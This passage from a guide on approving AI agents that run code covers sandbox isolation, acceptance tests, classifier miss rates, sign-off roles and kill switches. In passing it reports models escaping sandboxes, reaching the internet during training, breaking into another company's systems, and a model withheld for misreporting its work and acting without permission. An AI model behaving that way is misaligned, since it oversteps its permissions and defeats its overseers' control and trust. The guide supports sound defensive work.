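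The mandatory list suits a developer's laptop, where blocking reads or removing every secret would interrupt much ordinary work. A server that handles customer records usually needs far fewer files and tools, so the same restrictions would disrupt less work, and an assessor should normally make secret protection and narrow read access mandatory there. Goel's small experiment supports this, since removing secrets from the environment ended the leaks without preventing any task from finishing. NVIDIA itself tells organisations to adapt the controls to their use and their tolerance for risk.

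### Kinds of isolation

The main technical difference between sandboxes is whether the agent's code shares the host's kernel, which programs use to open files, start processes and send data. Code that shares the kernel might escape through a flaw in it.

Operating-system process limits let a program run on the ordinary machine but restrict what the kernel allows it to do. Every process the program starts inherits these restrictions. OpenAI chose this approach for Codex because developers often customise their laptops heavily and would find it hard to reproduce that setup in a separate environment.

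A container packages a program and the files it needs into an image and gives the program a separate view of the machine, but the container still shares the host's kernel. gVisor, a tool from Google, adds a substitute kernel that handles most of a container's requests, so the code has fewer ways to attack the host's kernel.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. Small virtual machines, or microVMs, leave out most of the simulated hardware of a full one so that they start faster. To reach the host, the agent's code would have to break out through the software that runs the virtual machine, and that software exposes much less to attack than a whole kernel does.

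WebAssembly is a compact program format. Code in this format runs inside another program, the runtime, and can use only the functions that the runtime provides. But the runtime uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in the runtime could expose the host.

Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, measured several of these on one server. They work for Edera, which sells a competing product, but their comparison of the other products is still useful. Starting a container took 0.57 seconds with Docker, the standard container software, and 0.68 seconds with gVisor. Kata Containers and Firecracker, which both use small virtual machines, took 1.9 and 2.4 seconds. Wang and Zheng list about 0.1 seconds for Firecracker. Moore and Zenla's figure is probably higher because they timed the whole process up to a running container, not just the start of the virtual machine.

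Wang and Zheng's process sandbox ran a trivial command in about 6 milliseconds, 44 times faster than Docker on the same workstation. In a database test, it matched the speed of the unprotected machine, while Docker reached about 76% of that speed. Wang and Zheng tested their own tool, and they describe the evaluation as preliminary.

The slowdown after start-up depends on what the code does. In Moore and Zenla's test of pure calculation, Docker, gVisor and Kata differed by less than 1%. Firecracker ran at half the speed, which they attribute to how their set-up used the processors. But a small web server that took 15 milliseconds to complete a test with Docker took 220 with gVisor, because the server constantly makes requests to the kernel. A sales analysis that reads one file and then calculates should slow down much less.

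*Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in a healthcare company, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20% to 40%. Neither made much difference to users, since each response from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Containers need not use much memory either. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that 512 containers at about 200 MB each used only 5% of a very large server's memory.

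Laboratory tests can understate start-up times because the image is already on the machine. *Readie* (2026) points out that a sandbox for data analysis must include packages such as pandas, and that the machine has to fetch images containing them from remote storage. Its system shortened start-up in tests on 15,000 scripts while keeping the isolation of a container.

Sharing a kernel can also let one user's job slow down another's. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured a program's memory performance over 80 minutes while adding another demanding program alongside it every ten minutes. The first program slowed down in ordinary containers and under gVisor, but not in a Firecracker virtual machine. WebAssembly's lightweight design should let it start faster than containers (*Kirin*, 2026), but an organisation still has to cap its use of the processor, disk and network separately. *Exploring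 and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) tested malicious programs that compete with others for these resources.

| Kind of isolation | Shares the host's kernel? | Cost in speed and effort | Setting it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Process limits** | Yes | Starts in milliseconds and needs no image, but the rules differ between operating systems | A developer's own laptop |
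| **Container** | Yes | Starts in about half a second, and somebody must maintain the image | One organisation's lower-risk code on a server |
| **Container with gVisor** | Partly | Starts almost as fast, but slows code that makes many kernel requests | Riskier code on servers that cannot run small virtual machines |
| **Small virtual machine** | No | About two seconds to a running container, and the server must support it | Code exposed to hostile files, or shared servers |
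| **Full virtual machine** | No | Usually the slowest to start, with a whole operating system to maintain | Agents that need a complete desktop or unusual software |
| **WebAssembly** | Only through the runtime | Very quick to start, but many existing programs need adapting | Short calculations with few outside needs |

If an assessor finds a product's own sandbox too weak, the organisation can sometimes use an external one instead of refusing the product. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) released three prototypes that run an agent's commands in WebAssembly, in Apple's container system or in a full virtual machine. All three work with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi.

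### When the sandbox fails to start

A safeguard fails closed if work stops without it and fails open if work continues. GitLab's sandbox fails open by default. It needs a particular program in the container image and permission to create isolated areas on the server. If either is missing, the job runs without the sandbox and the organisation's network rules don't apply. GitLab warns that a flow can run normally without this protection.

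Since version 19.6, an administrator or the owner of a top-level group can tick a box that makes such jobs fail instead, and individual projects cannot switch it off. GitLab warns that it can't guarantee isolation for a project that supplies its own container image or set-up script. The check looks for the sandbox program by name, and those projects control which program has that name. GitLab advises organisations to also limit network traffic with a firewall on the server, which would still work if the sandbox were missing.

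Failing open keeps work going when the sandbox has a fault. GitLab's incident report *2026-06-03* (2026) describes a change to the agent's default settings that stopped some tasks from starting whenever the sandbox was on, because the sandbox's network filter did not support the type of connection they needed. GitLab had to reverse the change. A team with an urgent release would be tempted to turn the sandbox off. An organisation that requires fail-closed behaviour should therefore decide beforehand how people will work while the agent is unavailable, and who may grant an exception.

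Other products, sometimes from the same company, make different choices. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a separate system for tool permissions that fails closed, giving the agent no tools if it cannot determine the rules. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* gives an example in which the cluster refuses to create any sandbox that lacks gVisor. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that the sandboxes built into coding agents may fall back silently when the machine lacks something they need.

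Users can also choose to run agents without a sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, lists Claude Code's sandbox as opt-in. Claude can ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff allows only two modes, both sandboxed, so employees can't select a mode without a sandbox.

An impact assessment should require that the agent cannot run code if any required part of the sandbox is missing. It should also require proof from inside the running environment that the sandbox is in place, since a settings file shows only the intended setup. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an open internet connection went unnoticed even though the prompts specified no internet access.

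GitLab has published a test called Sandbox Probe that provides this kind of proof. The agent runs two fixed scripts and posts the results, without choosing the checks or interpreting the output. The first line of the report shows whether the sandbox is active. Fourteen checks then compare the intended rules with the actual settings, test writing to permitted and protected folders, and test connections to five websites. All 14 gave the expected results in October 2026 under both of GitLab's network modes.

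The probe has gaps that GitLab acknowledges. It could not test the rule against reading login keys because the standard image has no such folder. It also doesn't test connections to the machine itself or to private network addresses, which bypass the filter and may matter most to a company worried about its internal databases.

### An acceptance test

An organisation can write its own short test along the same lines. Each forbidden action needs to be paired with a similar permitted one, because a sandbox in which nothing works would also block every forbidden action. Wang and Zheng tested their sandbox this way, with ten checks that included both allowed and refused actions.

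| Test | Expected result | What could make the result misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Read a forbidden file, then a file in the workspace | The first attempt fails and the second succeeds | The forbidden file does not exist |
| Write outside the workspace, then inside it | The first attempt fails and the second succeeds | Ordinary file permissions blocked the write, so the sandbox may be off |
| Contact an unlisted address, then a listed one if there is any | The first attempt fails and the second succeeds | The unlisted address was offline anyway |
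| Run a program past its time limit with a second process in the background | Both processes end at the limit | The tester checks only the first process |
| Stop a busy run from outside | All its processes end within the agreed time, its credentials stop working and the log survives | The run was about to finish by itself |
| Start a run with the sandbox deliberately disabled | The run refuses to start | The tester disables a part that the run does not need |

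For the first check, the tester should plant a harmless file containing a fake password. For the second, GitLab's probe runs under an account that could normally write anywhere, so a refusal must come from the sandbox. If the organisation's agent runs under a restricted account, the tester can choose a folder that the account could normally write to. For the third, the tester should use a test server that the organisation controls and check the server's log to confirm that nothing arrived.

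The test has to use the same account, image and start-up route as a real run, because a test run from an administrator's terminal might never go through the sandbox. The test should also be a fixed script, so that the results don't depend on which actions the model attempts.

For the sales-analysis agent, the tester would try to open the live database, the copying script and another user's upload, and all three attempts should fail. The tester would then check that the nightly copy can be opened but not changed. Because this agent has no listed addresses, every network connection should fail, including connections to the company's internal machines.

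The organisation should repeat the full test whenever somebody changes the image, account, network rules or sandbox software. A few of the checks are quick enough to run at the start of every job. Passing shows only that the sandbox blocked these actions on this occasion, and a determined attacker might still find another way out.

### Matching containment to the rating

The rating that matters here is the inherent risk, because the residual risk already assumes that containment works. Impact should usually count for more than likelihood, since estimates of likelihood are least reliable for attacks and rare disasters. Using the five-point impact scale from the sales-analysis example, an organisation might set minimum requirements like these:

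| Worst impact before safeguards | Isolation | Network and credentials | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 or 2** | Process limits or a container | Network off or a short list, and no readable secrets | Acceptance test before approval |
| **3** | A container with its own account, deleted after each run | Short list, with credentials outside | The same test again after every change |
| **4 or 5** | A separate kernel, or a dedicated machine that holds nothing else of value | No direct connection, with any necessary access through a program that checks each request | Also a brief check at the start of every run, and a second network block outside the sandbox |

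No study establishes exactly where these lines should fall, but the general direction has good support. Wang and Zheng, whose product relies on process limits, still recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code on a server that several customers share.

The sales-analysis agent belongs in the bottom row because two of its harms had an impact of 5 before safeguards. Each question could run in a new small virtual machine, which on Moore and Zenla's figures would take nearly two seconds longer than an ordinary container. With 1,000 questions a day, staff would wait about half an hour longer in total. The company could avoid most of that wait by starting some virtual machines in advance, which Narasimha also suggests.

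The company could instead use ordinary containers on a separate server that holds only the nightly copies and has no network route to the live database. Code that escaped from its container would have access to little of value, although it might still read other users' uploads. Keeping sensitive data off the host can partly substitute for stronger isolation, and a company without experience of virtual machines may find it easier to do well.

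Requiring the strongest containment everywhere could be counterproductive. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 68 of 80 respondents used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. The sample came largely from the researcher's network, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere. Many users in the survey also considered sandboxes awkward to set up and use. If an approved sandbox takes a day to configure, some staff will run the agent on their own laptops without one.

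### Harm that containment cannot prevent

Containment doesn't stop an agent from misusing the permissions it legitimately has. An agent with permission to change prices can set them all to £1 even if its virtual machine is flawless. The organisation can reduce that danger by limiting how much a price may change at once or by having somebody approve large changes, but it has to set those rules for the task, separately from the sandbox.

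Nor is the boundary itself certain to hold, since AI models have already broken out of sandboxes during tests.

Containment also cannot correct bad results. NVIDIA explicitly excludes inaccurate and manipulated output from its guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility. For the sales-analysis agent, wrong figures cause nearly all of the remaining expected loss, so the assessment should list the automatic comparison with the official accounts as a required safeguard alongside the technical ones. Somebody should test the comparison in the same way, by giving it a total that is 6% too high and checking that it raises an alarm.

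## Approval: who decides, and on what evidence

After the tests, someone has to decide whether the agent may run code. An organisation can ask people to approve the capability once before use, to approve each command during use, or to do both. People seem much better suited to the single decision, although most of the evidence for this comes from how poorly they judge individual commands when asked repeatedly.

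### How well people judge single commands

Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans. In auto mode, a language model classifier decides whether to allow or block proposed actions, instead of the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the main experiment behind the change. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

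The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of times the two disagreed, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Asking a tester as well as the classifier would therefore have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would have passed both.

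Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed level.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate isn't alarming by itself. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than prompts. It doesn't prove that they would spot a dangerous plan, because they may reject a plan for being clumsy or missing the point.

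Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to give to most of its customers. The testers were not working on their own systems, so a developer whose own files are at stake might check more carefully. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The study is good evidence that frequent prompts are a weak safeguard, but weaker evidence about how well a specialist would review two unusual requests a week.

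Anthropic's other evidence is less convincing. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work from those who chose manual approval. In a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so the classifier had very little to prevent.

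In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### When the instructions are unclear

An independent test gave a much worse figure. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared cluster or deleting old files. Many were vague about which items the user meant, and the user's items sat beside similar ones belonging to colleagues. A fixed rule determined exactly which items each request covered.

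The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of these. Some never reached the classifier, because auto mode permits edits to files in the user's project without a check, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control. Of the actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

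Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported a miss rate of 17%. The three figures are based on different versions of the product, different tasks and different definitions of a miss.

| | Anthropic's earlier test | Ji and colleagues | Tester study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | The original design | April 2026 | Mid-2026, after improvements |
| **Actions tested** | 52 real ones that staff had refused or that somebody flagged later | 142 unsafe ones from deliberately ambiguous tasks | 1,053 prompts with a clearly dangerous command |
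| **A miss means** | The classifier allowed an action the user hadn't authorised | Auto mode allowed a change to any item outside the authorised list, whether or not the classifier saw it | Auto mode allowed the command |
| **Missed** | 17% | 81% | 11% |

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rate with Anthropic's 17% because they designed their tasks to be hard. They used one model on invented systems, and another model judged the actions, agreeing with a human checker on 44 of 50 sampled. Anthropic's figure is also uncertain because it represents only about nine misses, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

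The results are more consistent than the percentages suggest. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Ji and colleagues built their whole test around that difficulty. The classifier seems good at recognising dangerous-looking commands but poor at working out whether the user meant a particular file or job. Nobody gave the same tasks to people, so the test doesn't show that a human approver would do better. The person who made the request does at least know which jobs are theirs, but that helps only if they are still reading the approval prompts.

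### Judging a command by its effects

Even an attentive approver may lack the information to decide. The command `make clean` usually deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project. A mistake in those instructions could make the same command delete the source code, and an approver who sees only the command could not tell.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proposed Caper, a system that judges commands by what they do. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, then runs the command in the original with the network off. It records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

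Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 development tasks in which carelessly doing what the user wants causes harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a program that the user wants to run also destroys a file. Each of these tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command.

| | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
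| **No approval** | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| **Auto mode, with a substitute classifier model** | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| **Caper inside Claude Code** | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| **Caper in the researchers' own software** | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on a model from OpenAI, so their figures for auto mode don't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. Their comparison of the same approving model with and without the report of effects is more informative. Without the report, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins and let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. With it, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%, which shows that the model was already strict enough but lacked good evidence.

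Caper took a median of about three seconds to decide. It covers only shell commands, and it can't reverse anything that leaves the container, so the network has to be off during the trial. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who adapts to the system. Wu and colleagues recommend using Caper with a sandbox, and with human review for high-stakes actions.

### What follows for capability approval

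If an agent proposed one dangerous command a week, about 45 would run in a year at the testers' rate, and about six at auto mode's rate in the same study. Even one mistake could be very expensive in a live payroll system, whereas six in a sealed copy of last month's sales would be a nuisance. A better classifier is well worth having, but the capability approval should assume that a dangerous command will eventually run and should limit what that command can reach.

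Per-command approval by people is still useful when the commands are few and serious. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Approval prompts for such changes should be rare, go to someone who understands the system, and describe the effect ("deletes 1,200 customer records") as well as the command. For the sales-analysis agent, per-command approval would be almost worthless because it would produce at least 1,000 prompts a day, and few finance staff can judge a Python program.

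Who approves commands may also change without anyone in the organisation deciding it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan as of 12 November. A company whose July assessment said "a developer approves each command" may have had a different safeguard by the autumn. A capability approval should name the mode and require administrators to fix it for the whole organisation, which Anthropic lets them do.

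People who approve capabilities also need evidence of effects. The description "runs Python in a sandbox" doesn't show an approver what the code can affect, much as the command `make clean` doesn't show a classifier what it will do. The acceptance test provides this evidence because it records what happened when a program tried to open the live database.

No study has measured how well people make capability approvals. The evidence for them is indirect, mainly that attention falls over a session and that users take more care over plans. A committee that receives 60 forms a month could easily become as inattentive as a developer after 50 prompts. An organisation can check this by borrowing Anthropic's method and adding an invented application to the queue with an obvious fault, such as an account that can write to the live database, to see whether the reviewers notice.

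### Who should sign

Approval should require signatures from the owner, who is the manager who would bear the loss if the agent went wrong, and from a security reviewer who had no part in building the agent. For the sales-analysis agent, the owner is the finance director, whose department would act on the wrong figures. The builder knows the most about the agent and should certify that the facts in the file are correct, but should not approve it alone. Builders want to see their work in use, and they tend to test for the failures they have already thought of.

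The owner wants the benefits, while the reviewer may be blamed for a break-in and gets no credit for a useful tool. Requiring both to sign lets each act as a check on the other. If they disagree, someone senior to both should decide and record the reason. The 40,000 customers would also bear part of the loss but have no say in the decision, so a privacy officer should also sign when an agent reads personal data.

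OpenAI separates these roles at a much larger scale. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 company policy, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. All three groups are part of OpenAI, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company has since agreed to give four outside evaluators access to internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Most companies can't arrange anything like that, but they can have someone from another team run the acceptance test.

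### What the file must contain

Microsoft's *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template*, a voluntary form for agents in high-risk environments, is a good starting point. It covers the agent's purpose, the people it affects, its data, possible discrimination, and whether each decision is reversible. In a table of approval gates, the organisation lists actions that need permission, such as payments above $10,000, and names an approver for each. Five people sign: the agent's owner, a security reviewer, a privacy reviewer, someone from legal or compliance, and a manager. The form ends with a review date and a list of events that prompt an earlier review.

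The template covers very little about code. Its checklist of ten security risks doesn't include code execution, and the closest item is misuse of tools. It has no fields for the interpreter, the account the code runs under, the files it can open or the network addresses it can contact. A team could complete every box for the first version of the sales-analysis agent without mentioning the developer's service account. Microsoft does include yes-or-no boxes for a kill switch and a rollback procedure, but ticking them doesn't show that either works.

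An organisation can fix this with one extra page, and should attach evidence to each answer.

| Question | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|
| Which interpreter and packages can the agent use, and who can start a run? | The product's settings and the list of installed packages |
| Which account does the code run under? | A test, from inside the sandbox, of what that account can open |
| What can the code read, change and contact? | The reach graph and the dated results of the acceptance test |
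| Does a person or a program approve single commands? | The fixed setting, and any known miss rate |
| How would staff stop a run and restore the data? | Times from a practice stop and a practice restore |
| What must be true for the risk ratings to hold? | Each assumption, with the name of the person who tested it |

The last row, which covers assumptions, is easy to leave out. In OpenAI's September incident, the assumption that the model had no live internet access proved false. An approver who sees such an assumption written down with no name beside it can tell what is missing and ask for it.

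### Safety cases and the halt system at OpenAI

OpenAI bases its reviews on written safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it is less certain how the model will behave. In the employee stage, staff can connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems, so OpenAI puts more weight on the model's training and on live monitoring.

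A company that introduces an agent in phases could hold a similar review before each phase, because good behavior in a sealed container doesn't show how the agent will handle email.

Safety cases have limits too. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling them an "aspirational north star". The company admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It also says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, but not how often the group does so.

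Under Control Room, the halt system described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), a research job in which a model acts as an agent can run only if it has an approved safety case. The job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that number is still valid each time the job requests output. The software refuses further requests within 35 seconds of a stop order. It also refuses every request if Control Room is unavailable.

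OpenAI built its kill switch after the September incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged the model's connection to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as staff expected, and they were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had already announced that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. A capability approval should therefore name the person on duty who can stop the agent, and let that person do so before anyone knows whether the alarm is real.

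The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the underlying process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program that is deleting files doesn't need any more text from a model to finish, so the design would not by itself be a complete stop control for an agent that runs code. OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room and no figures on how often the company has used it.

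### Four possible decisions

The signers can refuse, approve, approve with conditions, or approve a limited trial.

Approvers should refuse when no practical safeguard brings the risk within what the owner will accept, or when the file has too little evidence to tell. A refusal applies to one version and need not be permanent. OpenAI decided against releasing its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that this was because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

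Plain approval suits an agent whose code can reach nothing of value, like the container of public sales figures.

Approval with conditions will probably be the most common result for agents that run code. A condition should be something a person can check, such as "the run will not start without the sandbox", rather than a vague promise such as "the team will monitor the agent closely". The signers should separate conditions that the team must meet before the first run from those it must keep meeting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a large-scale example. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused its most capable models in research jobs that could run code or use internet tools. It later restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed each job before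 letting it resume.

A limited trial makes sense when the remaining doubt is about ordinary behaviour, and the signers should write down what they want to learn from it. If 20 finance staff each asked five questions a day for ten working days, the company would get 1,000 runs. If none failed, the rate of ordinary failures would probably be below about 0.3%. The trial would show almost nothing about attacks, so the sandbox has to be complete before the trial starts. OpenAI used the failures from its limited trial of a long-running model to build new tests and add monitoring of whole runs. A trial should end on a fixed date with a new decision, because otherwise it tends to become permanent.

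### Delay and unapproved tools

Sign-offs take time, and people who can't wait may use something nobody has approved. Permission prompts have already had a similar effect. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that almost half of active command-line users had written standing rules to allow some shell commands. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was leading engineers to skip the checks entirely. These findings are about prompts, not capability approvals, but the motive would be the same. Delays can also be long. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter research environments caused significant costs and delays, and that in August many jobs were still waiting to move to them.

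The best approach is to approve an environment once and let many agents use it. A company might offer a standard sandbox with a fixed set of Python packages, no network, no credentials and a folder for approved data. Its security team would assess and test this sandbox thoroughly. A team whose agent can work within the sandbox would state what data the agent will use and who will rely on the results, and could start the same day. Only an agent that needs something more, such as a database connection, would go through a full review. Making the safe option quick in this way is a better defence against unapproved tools than a strict policy.

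A flaw in the standard sandbox exposes every agent that uses it, so the sandbox needs a named owner, repeated tests and a list of the agents inside it. The owner should also track requests for exceptions. If ten teams ask for the same package source, the company should assess it properly and offer a second standard environment, because otherwise some of those teams will find their own way to get the packages.

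### A decision record for the sales-analysis agent

The record can fit on one page, with the rest of the file attached. In this case, it shows that the developer's second proposal was approved with one addition, a comparison with the official accounts, which reduces the expected yearly loss to £8,110.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | 7 December 2026: refuse the first proposal, with the developer's service account and open internet access. Approve the second with conditions. |
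| **Permitted use** | The agent may write and run Python to answer sales questions from 200 finance staff. |
| **Reach** | The code can read a nightly copy of 40,000 customer records, without names, and the current user's uploads. It cannot reach the live database, the copying script, other users' files or any network address. |
| **Containment** | Each question runs in a new small virtual machine, which the system then deletes. Only images and plain text leave it. |
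| **Conditions before first use** | The acceptance test passes, runs refuse to start without the sandbox, and the comparison with the official accounts catches a planted 6% error. |
| **Per-command approval** | None. The safeguards do not depend on staff reading code. |
| **Remaining risk** | Expected loss of £8,110 a year, mostly from wrong figures. Worst plausible loss of £10 million, if the live database leaks despite the safeguards. |
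| **Stop control** | The security officer on duty may end all runs without asking the owner. |
| **Signed** | Finance director as owner, security reviewer and privacy officer. The developer certifies the facts. |
| **Earlier review** | After any incident, or any change to the model, account, data, packages or network rules. |
| **Expiry** | 7 June 2027. The agent's account closes automatically on that date unless all three signers renew the approval. |
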